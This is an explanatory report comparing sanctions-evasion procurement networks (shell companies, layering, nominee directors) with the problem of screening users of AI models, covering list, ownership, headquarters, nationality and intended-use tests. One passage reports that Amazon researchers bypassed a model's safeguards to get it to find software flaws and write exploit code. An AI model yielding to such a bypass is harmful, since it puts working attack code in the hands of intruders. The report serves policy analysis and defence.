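# What Sanctions Evasion Networks Reveal About Screening Users of Powerful AI Models

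## Sanctions, customer screening and the ways AI is sold

Iran, North Korea and Russia need foreign parts and materials for their weapons, but many of the countries that make these goods forbid their companies to supply those three governments. The governments buy the goods anyway through procurement networks, which are companies and people who place the orders and pay the bills while hiding that a weapons programme is the buyer. Sellers try to stop them by screening, which means checking a customer before or during a sale to decide whether to serve them. Court files, sanctions notices and official inquiries going back decades record how often and in what ways screening has failed.

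Companies that sell powerful AI models, or rent out the chips that run them, want to know the end user, meaning the person or organisation that finally uses the product, regardless of who signed up or paid. Exporters of electronics and chemicals have long had much the same problem, and their results are some of the best evidence available on how well AI companies could identify end users.

### The rules that sellers work under

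Sanctions are penalties that a government, or a body such as the United Nations, imposes on a country, organisation or person, usually by cutting off trade, money or travel. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them. Its standard measure is to block property, which OFAC describes as a freeze. The owner keeps legal title but cannot sell or move the asset, and Americans may not deal with the owner. Iran and North Korea are also under near-total embargoes on most business with anyone there, while Russia faces narrower bans on particular goods and services, plus very long lists of names. The EU's October 2026 package, its largest so far, covered 1,569 individuals and entities, mainly in Russia's military industry (Reddy, 2026, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*). An address outside an embargoed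 country is weak evidence that a customer has no ties to it. Some of the 13 parties the US sanctioned in September 2026 for helping Iran buy weapons and components were in Russia, China, Hong Kong and Pakistan (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement*).

Export controls start from the product. A government lists items that need a licence, and the exporter has to apply for one. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the item, the destination, the end use and the end user (BIS, 2024). It also keeps the Entity List, a list of parties to whom exports of controlled items need a licence. The EU has a similar system. Its catch-all rule, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, requires authorisation even for an unlisted dual-use item if somebody intends it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military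 use in a country under an arms embargo. Refusals are rare. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 133,470 authorisations and notifications for 2024, worth €77.6 billion, against 487 denials. About 85% of the 133,470 fell under EU or national general authorisations, which are standing permissions for certain destinations. The number of denials doesn't show the detection rate (the share of dangerous customers that a check flags), because a buyer with a good cover story ends up among the approvals.

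Dual-use goods are items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses. The EU's list includes nuclear materials, computers, lasers and avionics. These goods make screening hard because the seller can learn almost nothing about the intended use from the order. For example, the U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Missile and UAV Procurement Networks*, a sanctions notice of April 2026, describes a Turkish textile company that made hundreds of shipments of cotton linters, a cotton fibre, to an Iranian buyer. Factories process the fibre into nitrocellulose, which improves the solid-fuel motors that ballistic missiles commonly use.

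### What the three countries look for abroad

The same notice also lists Iran's purchases of carbon fibre, dozens of tonnes of sodium perchlorate (an ingredient of missile propellant) and thousands of servomotors, small precision motors of a type that investigators have found in downed Shahed-136 attack drones. BIS, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom have together drawn up a list of 50 types of goods that Russia wants for its weapons programmes. The list identifies the goods by customs code, so each entry covers a whole class of products.

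North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in October 2006. Between 2009 and 2024 a UN panel documented hundreds of cases in which it evaded them to get sensitive goods or raise money, according to *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a study for the London defence institute RUSI. In October 2026 the US sanctioned ten North Koreans and Russians over schemes in which IT workers defraud American businesses and the proceeds help pay for weapons, according to *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals* (Sokolin, 2026). North Korea also earns money from manual labour abroad. Before publishing *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (MSMT, 2026), eleven states that jointly monitor the sanctions wrote to 35 countries about North Korean labourers working there.

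### One ordinary screening

Suppose an American distributor of network equipment gets its first order from a trading company in Dubai. The distributor then verifies who the company is, who owns it and what it wants the product for. This is a version of what banks call know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

Screening begins with software that compares the customer's name with the government lists, allowing for differences in spelling. OFAC's search tool matches by characters and by sound, according to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021). Loose matching produces false positives, harmless customers whom the check flags as dangerous, so a person then has to look at each hit. OFAC recommends dismissing a hit if a person's name matches a ship's or if only the surname matches. If more of the name fits, the seller compares address, nationality, passport number, date of birth and known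 aliases. This process can catch a listed party who trades under a listed name, but a clean result means only that the name on the order does not resemble one on the lists. The public lists are also incomplete, since BIS writes privately to exporters about risky buyers who appear on none of them.

The name also has to be the customer's real one, and checking that usually means checking documents. Arnold, working mainly from expert interviews and official reports, warns that generative AI can now mass-produce convincing driving licences and bank statements, while the people checking them still work largely by hand.

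The next step is to check who owns the customer. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or through other companies, even if the company itself is on no list. Two blocked shareholders with 25 percent each are enough. The rule does not cover a company whose only blocked shareholder holds 49 percent, even if that person runs the business in practice, but OFAC advises caution with such companies and may list them later. The check relies on accurate ownership records, so it misses a blocked beneficial owner, the person who in fact owns or controls a company, if the register shows somebody else.

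Then the distributor asks what the equipment is for and checks whether the answer makes sense. BIS's guidance to exporters gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. A mismatch like that is good evidence of trouble, but a plausible answer is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a competent evader picks a cover business that would ordinarily need the goods.

What remains is to follow up warning signs. BIS publishes 29 of these "red flags", among them a customer with little business background, one who turns down routine installation, and a freight forwarder (a company that ships goods for others) as the final destination. The legal duty here is narrower than many people would guess. If nothing looks wrong, the exporter may take the customer's word and has no general obligation to "go behind" it. If something does look wrong, the exporter must ask and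 weigh the answer. A satisfactory explanation lets the sale go ahead; if doubts remain, the exporter should either drop it or put the facts to BIS. It also may not avoid learning things on purpose, for instance by telling its sales staff not to discuss end use. So the follow-up depends on the customer having made a visible mistake. (The legal tests for when a seller must refuse a customer are a separate matter.)

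An Iranian network recently got round most of this at once. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Network Defrauding U.S. Firms to Supply Tehran’s Military*, from mid-2026, an Iranian named Ali Majd Sepehr posed as small American businesses to order network security and encryption products from other small American businesses. He set up web domains imitating the companies he posed as, and an associate in Italy used a US financial account to pay for their registration. American freight forwarders sent the goods to Dubai, where two local companies received them for re-export to Iran. The end users included Iran's defence ministry. Dozens of IT companies, resellers and vendors lost millions of dollars.

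Three of the four steps in the distributor's routine could have found nothing wrong with one of those orders. The name belonged to a real American company that was on no list, a search for its owners would have turned up that company's real owners, and it is very plausible for a small IT firm to buy network equipment. The remaining warning signs were the freight forwarder's address and a web domain that the real company did not own, and a busy sales office could easily have missed both. Treasury's notice does not describe the sellers' checks, so the case does not show whether careful screening would have failed or whether nobody screened carefully.

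### Three ways of selling AI

A customer can use a model through the developer's own app or its API, which lets software send requests to a model running on the provider's machines. A cloud company or another reseller may also sell access to the same model, in which case the reseller signs the contract and bills the customer. Or the customer can rent chips from a compute provider and use them to run or train a model of its choice. How much the seller can see differs a good deal between these routes.

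| Route | Identity and payment | Content of requests | Volume of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API | Developer holds the account and payment details | Developer's systems process every request; contracts may limit what it keeps or reads | Developer sees it account by account |
| Cloud company or reseller | Intermediary holds them; developer learns what the contract gives it | Depends on whose machines run the model, and on the contract | Intermediary sees each customer; developer may see only a total |
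| Rented chips | Compute provider holds billing details | Hidden without access to the customer's code and data | Compute provider sees hours of chip use |

The last row is based on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which examines what compute providers can learn without reading a customer's data. Billing records and basic data on how the hardware behaves would probably let a provider distinguish large-scale training from running a finished model, and measure how much computing each job used. The provider could not tell from these records what data went into the training, so it could know that a customer is training a very large model without knowing whether it is a translation system or a weapons tool.

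The problem in the middle row is that the reseller may know the customer but not look at the requests, while the developer knows what misuse of its model looks like but never deals with the customer. Some users don't deal with a seller at all, because anyone with suitable hardware can download an openly released model and run it at home.

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed KYC checks for chip rental in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, when no US rule required cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. The government would set a threshold of computing use, and providers would identify the customers above it, keep records and report those who fitted a high-risk profile. The scheme was aimed at the development of frontier models and did not cover the use of finished ones.

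### Which users are dangerous

That gap matters because some dangerous users don't need much computing power. It helps to distinguish three kinds of dangerous user. Measurements are lacking, so the comments on how each kind would use AI are inferences from its aims.

A state weapons programme has money, staff and time. Iran's defence ministry, for example, is responsible for research, development and manufacturing across the country's arms industry. Such a body would probably use AI as any engineering firm does, steadily and in large volumes, for work that mostly looks innocent. It might also want to rent chips in bulk to train its own models. The volume of use would be easy to see, but it would look like that of a normal corporate account, and the state can afford to set up a company to hold the account.

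State hacking units have similar backing. The US government treats them as part of the same problem in its statement of 24 August 2026, which covers both Iran's weapons procurement and its intrusions into American infrastructure and appears in Iran Watch's *U.S. Implements Operation Economic Outcast Sanctioning Iran’s Military Activities* (2026). A hacking unit's requests would probably be easier to recognise from their content than an engineer's if legitimate security testers didn't ask for many of the same things. A hacking unit can also abandon accounts more easily than a company with a long engineering project can.

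A small group that wants a weapon, such as a biological one, is a different sort of customer. It has little money and no companies, and it may need only a modest number of conversations with a capable model. Its use would be too small to reach any compute threshold, there would be no company ownership to check, and its members would not appear on any list if no government had noticed them. The content of its requests may be the only sign of what it intends.

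Sellers of controlled goods still supplied the first kind of buyer, despite decades of practice and the threat of legal penalties. Their record probably overstates what an AI company can learn about a customer at sign-up, because an AI account can be opened without a shipping address, a freight forwarder or a customs form, and several of the BIS red flags depend on these. But it probably understates what the company could learn over the following months if it keeps checking. A manufacturer loses sight of a servomotor once it leaves the warehouse, while an AI seller supplies the product every day and can stop at any moment, an advantage that Egan and Heim stressed for rented chips.

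## Who counts as a prohibited customer

An AI company can cut off a customer at any moment, but it needs a rule for deciding which ones. Current rules are based on six things: whether the customer's name is on a list, who owns it, where it is, where its ultimate parent company is headquartered, what nationality its people hold, and how it intends to use the product. Only intended use directly concerns danger. Governments and companies use the other five as stand-ins because a seller may be able to check them before the sale.

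### Lists and owners

The Pentagon's Section 1260H list, named after a section of a US defence law, covers companies that the department accuses of ties to China's military. According to Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, the latest update added 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) mentions makers of electric cars, solar panels, display screens and drones among the additions. The Pentagon also removed ten companies because it had found that they do not operate in the United States, even indirectly, which has no bearing on whether they help the Chinese army. A seller who used the list as a guide to danger would refuse a solar-panel maker that wanted help with its invoices, but would serve all ten removed companies and any company registered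 too recently to be listed.

Ownership rules are meant to cover a listed company's subsidiaries without naming each one. The Treasury's 50 percent rule does this for blocked parties. In September 2025, the Commerce Department issued its own version, the Affiliates Rule, to close what Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* calls a loophole for foreign companies. It extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries, using the same threshold of at least 50 percent ownership. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), a subsidiary restricted under the rule also counts as a restricted owner when a seller checks the companies it owns.

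The rule has odd results in long ownership chains. If a listed company owns half of company B, B owns half of C, and C owns half of D, the rule covers D, even though the listed company's economic share in D is only 12.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Neither this rule nor the Treasury's would cover D if the listed company held a direct 49 percent stake, which would give it far more say in D.

Commerce's rule is suspended, but the Treasury's still applies. BIS suspended the Commerce rule from 10 November 2025, about six weeks after issuing it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) describes the original suspension as part of the US-China trade deal, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects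 the extension to the same truce. For now, a subsidiary does not need a licence just because an Entity List company owns it outright, but it does if BIS has listed the subsidiary too.

### Location and headquarters

A rule based on location blocks a dentist in Minsk but allows a trading company in Dubai, even if that company is acting for a sanctioned buyer. Customers can also easily evade the rule by routing their internet traffic through another country.

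With a headquarters test, the seller classifies a customer by the home country of the company at the top of its ownership chain. The US rule of November 2026 on rented computing power uses this test for customers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unlike a list, the test covers a new subsidiary from its first day. But it treats a Chinese toymaker and a Chinese missile supplier alike, and it misses buyers whose companies really do belong to someone elsewhere. The Turkish textile company that shipped cotton linters to Iran would presumably have passed it. Like the ownership test, it fails when a shell company hides the real owner.

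### The order to cut off foreign nationals

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that this included its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched both models off for everyone,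 including Americans.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the definition Commerce used counts as a foreign national any person who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as any organisation incorporated elsewhere. A Russian citizen with American permanent residence could therefore go on using the models, while a Canadian colleague without it could not. Because residence mattered as well as citizenship, passport scans would not have been enough to screen users. For a business account, Anthropic would have needed to know the citizenship and residence status of each employee who used the models.

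The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, in which BIS confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. BIS had used these letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds cited in this one. The first is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that risk ending up with military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. That regulation depends on both the intended use and the country, but the order applied to every foreigner whatever their country or purpose, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

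It is also doubtful whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. US rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, called a deemed export, even if it happens in the United States. But a person who uses a model over the internet never sees its weights (the numbers that make it up) or its code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

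Two arguments support the government's position. First, someone can put a huge number of questions to a model and train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. If that works, access does slowly transfer some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that compiled software is exempt from the deemed-export rule even though engineers can, with effort, work back from it to the source code. Second, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contains the information necessary to build or use a controlled item, such as a hacking tool. But Commerce's letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers. Given these arguments, the government's case looks weak for ordinary users and much stronger for staff who handle the weights.

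A report from researchers at Amazon had alarmed the government. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said this amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called it a narrow bypass. In its own tests, other models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If that result is correct, a hacker in Beijing could still use other models to do everything the Amazon report had demonstrated.

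On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order before Commerce lifted it.

Anthropic never sorted its users by nationality. As the order ended, it further restricted what all users could ask by training a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It did, however, amend its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes was an effort to comply with the directive.

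### Intended use

A filter of this kind is about as close as an AI company gets to testing what a customer intends. Unlike an exporter, the company can watch what customers do with its product, so its rules can address conduct from the start. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) governs how people use its products and excludes no industry as such. It also applies to users who come through a cloud company or an authorised reseller.

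But a request is weak evidence of a purpose. Someone who asks a model to look for flaws in a piece of software may want to repair it or break into it, and the words can be identical. Anthropic therefore sets its filters to block many requests that it considers probably harmless, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The filter it added in June blocks even more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. So this test wrongly blocks mostly programmers and security staff. They usually lose one answer, whereas under a nationality test they would lose their account. In Fable 5's case, the blocked request goes to an older model instead. The company also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate bypasses, a policy it admits causes real problems with customers.

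The test also misses an engineer in a missile programme who wants help with a spreadsheet or a heat-flow calculation and doesn't need to ask about missiles.

### The Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had been supplying advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both companies confirmed this, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list. Tencent had been on it since 2025, but the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu only in June 2026, about a month before the report, according to Fortune (2026).

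The sales were lawful. US export controls apply to particular entities and places, and Singapore was not a restricted place (The News International, *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, 2026). The 1260H list does not forbid sales either. Kobes and colleagues describe its consequences mainly as risks for government contractors and their vendors. Reinstating the Affiliates Rule alone would not have changed this, because it extends the Entity List and some other lists but not the 1260H list. Even an Entity List entry might not have stopped the sales if using a model remotely isn't an export.

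So the companies had to decide for themselves, and they chose differently. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026) gives their explanations. OpenAI does not offer its models directly in China, but it lets companies with Chinese owners or managers use them in places where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation. It said it considers more than a customer's nationality or origin. Google offers its services in Hong Kong and Singapore on terms that forbid distillation, but concedes that a geographical limit alone is easy to evade.

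Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bans companies that are controlled, through ownership, from places where Anthropic does not sell, wherever those companies operate. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned by businesses headquartered in those places. The stated reason is that a government such as China's can legally compel its companies to share data or work with its intelligence services, even if the people at those companies object. Anthropic also worries that subsidiaries abroad could use Claude to build military applications or distil it for their parent companies. An executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

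Anthropic's ownership threshold is "more than 50 percent", while Commerce's is "at least 50 percent". A joint venture in which a Chinese group holds exactly half therefore meets Commerce's threshold but not Anthropic's, although Anthropic's broader wording about control might still cover it.

OpenAI's approach depends on good monitoring, and the evidence on its monitoring is mixed. In June it suspected Alibaba-linked users of distillation, cut them off from its API and informed the US authorities. But those users had access to the model until then, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* notes that OpenAI disclosed the suspension only after the Financial Times contacted it. Anthropic's approach depends instead on knowing who owns its customers. The company told the newspaper that its ban was hard to enforce and that it had begun closing the routes around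 it only the week before, about ten months after announcing the ban. Neither company has published figures showing which method misses more prohibited customers.

### Russian passports

In late October 2026, users began to complain that Anthropic had closed their accounts right after they verified their identity. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) collected several cases. Anthropic had asked these users to verify themselves through Persona, an outside service that photographs an identity document and scans the user's face. They uploaded Russian passports and immediately lost access. One was a paying customer living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, and others lived in Georgia and Armenia. The user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic said its systems had found a "large number of signals" of policy violations but did not specify them.

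Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality caused the suspensions, as Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) points out. At the time of the complaints, its published policy listed supported countries and did not mention citizenship. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce the company's policies and meet legal obligations. In June a spokesperson said that the privacy policy's new provision on identity documents concerned a small group of accounts that the company had flagged but not banned, and that it would let those users appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

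It's hard to tell from this what rule the company was applying. The timing suggests that the passport mattered. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) says that access from an unsupported region, or unauthorised resale, can trigger an identity check, so some of these accounts may already have been under suspicion. A Russian living in Tbilisi who opened Claude on a visit home could fall into that group. Some users with Chinese passports lost their accounts and others passed the check, which counts against a blanket ban by passport, at least for China. The company may instead treat a passport as evidence of where someone lives unless they can show otherwise. Meduza's sources said that the bans affected Russians abroad who had no residence permit in another country. People who pass a check rarely post about it, and Anthropic had released no totals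 by 12 November, so outsiders can't work out what share of Russian passport holders it turned away.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new terms on 8 October, before Meduza's report, and presented most of the changes as clarifications. The terms came into force on 12 November. Under the accompanying regional rules, people in unsupported regions may not use Claude, and neither may companies abroad that are controlled from those regions. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reports that the ban covers organisations controlled by people from Russia and extends to access through cloud platforms. *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the ban applies to a barred organisation's employees wherever they are.

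By that account, a Canadian engineer in Toronto may not use Claude at work if the employer has its headquarters in Shanghai, but a Chinese engineer at a Toronto bank may. The rule is less clear for a small software company that Russian émigrés run from Yerevan. The company is prohibited if "persons from Russia" means people with Russian passports. It may use Claude if the phrase means people who live in Russia, and EconoTimes' description of companies controlled from unsupported areas supports that reading.

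None of the reported terms makes a passport a ground for refusal. If the users' accounts are right and Anthropic refused them solely because of their passports, it was enforcing a stricter rule than its own terms. Such a practice would mainly burden people who show their real documents, because a procurement network can pass the check by using a nominee, a person from another country who lends it an identity.

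### How far each test tracks danger

The table sets the six tests against the three kinds of dangerous user. The entries are judgements based on the cases above, and they assume the user makes some effort to hide.

| Test | State weapons programme | State hacking unit | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name on a list | Catches known buyers under their own names | Catches almost nobody, since a unit need not sign up as itself | Works only if a government already knows the members |
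| Ownership | Catches open subsidiaries | Little use against personal accounts | No company to check |
| Location | Catches careless staff at home | Easy to evade by routing traffic abroad | Misses groups in permitted countries |
| Parent's headquarters | Catches new subsidiaries too, but misses foreign-owned front companies | Little use against personal accounts | No company to check |
| Nationality | Misses foreign intermediaries | Misses borrowed identities | Misses citizens of permitted countries |
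| Intended use | Weak, because most of the work looks ordinary | Fair, though security testers ask for similar things | Probably the best sign available |

How well the headquarters test works depends on the threat the seller is worried about. If the seller is worried that Alibaba will distil a model, the threat is the parent company itself, so a rule about parent companies targets the right company. The rule does much less against a weapons programme that buys through other people's companies.

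Nationality is the worst of the six criteria. Its June version excluded nearly everyone in the world, yet any seller that accepted customers' claimed identities without checking them would still have admitted Ali Majd Sepehr's Iranian network, which posed as small American businesses. Banning only people with Russian or Chinese passports would wrongly exclude far fewer people, but it would miss the same networks.

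Intended use is the only test with a real chance of catching a small group, and the only one that can improve after sign-up, as requests accumulate. How well it works depends on how much of the customers' work the company can read and how many harmless requests it is willing to block.

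## Shell companies that hide the owner

A buyer can defeat ownership and headquarters tests quite cheaply by putting a company between itself and the seller.

A shell company is a registered company with little or no business of its own. The law still treats it as a person, so it can open a bank account, own property and sue. *Global Shell Games*, a study by Findley, Nielson and Sharman of the firms that sell such companies, reports that one costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and takes a few hours or days to obtain. It also notes that most shell companies serve legal purposes, such as holding other assets. A seller that refused every customer without staff or products would turn away many honest customers.

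A front company does some real business while also acting for a hidden party. Arnold gives the example of Kim Chol Sok, a North Korean who ran hotels, restaurants and casinos in Cambodia using fake passports and identity papers. The takings supported North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. These businesses raised money rather than buying parts, but a hotel with real guests and tax bills would also be good cover for a buyer.

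A shelf company is a shell that someone registered and left unused, to sell later to a buyer who wants an old registration date. A seller who is wary of customers registered only a month ago may catch a new shell but will miss a shelf company.

Buyers usually get shell companies from corporate service providers, which file the paperwork and pay the registration fee. Many providers also supply an office address or a nominee director. The provider is often the only party that deals with the real owner.

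### Layering

Layering means adding companies or jurisdictions between buyer and seller, each of which removes one fact that the seller could have checked. Suppose an Iranian weapons programme wants an American oscilloscope. If it orders in its own name, a check against the sanctions list stops it. If a Dubai trading company places the order, the seller no longer sees the programme's name and has to look up who owns the Dubai company. If the owner is a company in Cyprus, the seller needs a second register in another country. If that company's only listed officer is a nominee, the search ends with someone who has no control over the company. Another company can pay the bill, so that the bank account doesn't reveal the buyer either.

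Police have similar trouble, because their powers mostly stop at the border. If the provider that formed the company never asked who the client was, it cannot identify the client even under a court order. As one provider told Findley and colleagues, "no information is taken, so none can be given". The layers can also be in well-known countries. Iran hid its ownership of oil tankers behind companies in Germany, Malta and Cyprus.

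Each layer of shell companies also costs money, requires paperwork, and gives the network another chance to make a mistake. Buyers have often succeeded with very few layers.

### An Iranian buyer of drone parts

In April 2025 American prosecutors charged an Iranian company, Rah Roshd, and two of its managers with procuring US-made parts for Iranian military drones. The account below is the prosecution's, taken mainly from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Iranian Company and Two Iranian Nationals Charged*. Hossein Akbari ran the company. Its commercial manager, Reza Amidi, had previously held the same job at Qods Aviation Industries, an Iranian company under US sanctions that was one of the end users of the parts.

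The two men hid Rah Roshd from American suppliers by claiming to represent one company in the United Arab Emirates and another in Belgium, and said that the parts would go there. Export Compliance Daily's *US Sanctions Indicts Members of Iran Drone Procurement Network* (2025) describes these as unrelated companies. The men posed as the Emirati company using an email address that misspelled its name. As with the Iranian network that posed as small American businesses, a supplier that checked sanctions lists and ownership would have checked the wrong company. But the supplier could have noticed the misspelling, and calling the Emirati company's publicly listed number would probably have exposed the scheme.

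At least three of the shell companies, all in the Emirates, paid a Chinese company for motors, although it had sent its invoices to Rah Roshd, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Two of the three also paid another Chinese company for pneumatic masts, which are used with the Mohajer-6 drone. Akbari did not always use a cover story in China. He told suppliers there by email that he was buying drone parts for shipment to Iran.

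The payments for the motors passed through US correspondent accounts, which American banks hold for foreign banks. An American bank handling such a payment sees an Emirati company paying a Chinese one, which is ordinary. It would have had to ask for the invoice to learn that the customer was someone other than the Emirati company.

In September 2022 the Ukrainian air force shot down a Mohajer-6 drone that Russian forces were using. It contained parts from several American companies, including one whose products Rah Roshd had sold to Iran.

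The manufacturer had the misspelled address, the banks had the payers' names, and the Chinese supplier had the true customer's name, but they had no routine reason to share this information. An AI company that sells directly has an advantage because it can check whether a customer's registration, payment and requests are consistent.

A shell company is cheap to replace, but money seized from its account may be harder to replace. In another Iranian drone case, the U.S. Justice Department seized more than $800,000 from companies tied to the network, according to the department's *Iranian National Charged with Unlawfully Procuring Microelectronics Used in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*.

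### A New Zealand company and North Korean arms

In December 2009, officials in Bangkok searched a cargo plane and found North Korean weapons on their way to Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane. Although North Korea was selling rather than buying, the shell company did the same job as in a procurement network by giving the plane's owner a customer that looked harmless.

*Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman's book version of the shell-company study, reports that a provider called GT Group set the company up. New Zealand law required the company to name only one director, who could be a nominee, and let the owners stay anonymous. A court later convicted the nominee, Lu Zhang, of 74 counts of giving false information. When the book came out, nobody had identified the people behind the deal.

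The plane's owner could have looked the company up and found a valid registration in a well-regarded country, with one named director. The company would have passed location and headquarters tests. The warning sign was that a company with no business record wanted a cargo plane. That raised the obvious question of whom the director was acting for, but no public record could have confirmed the answer.

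One of North Korea's biggest sanctions-evading networks, Ocean Maritime Management, consisted of dozens of shell companies registered around the world, according to *Beware the Robots*, a 2025 RUSI commentary by Arnold. If a government sanctions one of these companies, the rest can keep operating until it finds them too.

### Asking 3,773 firms for an anonymous company

Findley and colleagues tested how hard it is to get an untraceable company. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 service providers in 182 countries. They asked each provider what a company would cost and which identity documents it needed.

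The benchmark was a rule of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. The rule requires that authorities be able to find out who really owns a company. The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant only if the provider asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID.

They varied the customer at random. The low-risk customer was a consultant from a country such as Sweden or New Zealand. The corruption-risk customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk customer was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Because they assigned the emails to providers at random, differences in the replies should come from the customer's profile.

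Of the providers that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none. In the separate American sample, 10 of 1,722 providers met the full standard. The table shows the effect of risk in the international sample; the last column is calculated from the study's counts.

| Customer profile | No reply | Offered a company without any ID | Asked for certified ID, as a share of replies |
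|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 45% | 8.7% | 34% |
| Corruption | 54% | 8.9% | 33% |
| Terrorism | 58% | 5.4% | 37% |

Suspicious customers got fewer replies. But the providers that did reply asked for certified documents about as often whoever was writing, and they offered the customer with the corruption profile as many anonymous companies as they offered the low-risk customer. Only the customer with the terrorism profile had a harder time, having to approach an average of 18.5 providers to get an offer without ID, compared with 11.5 for the low-risk customer.

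Most of the providers' silence had nothing to do with risk. When the researchers sent a harmless follow-up to the providers that had never answered, over 90 percent ignored that too. But customers with the terrorism profile went unanswered 13 percentage points more often than low-risk customers, and risk probably explains that difference, since both groups wrote to similar firms.

Even this partial screening does little against a persistent buyer, who needs only one lax provider. At a rate of 5.4 percent, a buyer who wrote to 30 providers would have roughly a four in five chance of getting at least one offer without ID, if the providers decide independently.

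Contrary to some assumptions, the experiment also found that anonymous companies were hardest to get in tax havens. Customers had to approach an average of 25.2 providers there, compared with 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. In *Anonymous shell companies*, a version of the experiment covering 1,639 firms in 176 countries, Allred, Findley and colleagues also found that firms in rich countries were less compliant than those in developing ones. An AI company would therefore have been wrong to trust a Delaware address more than a Cayman one.

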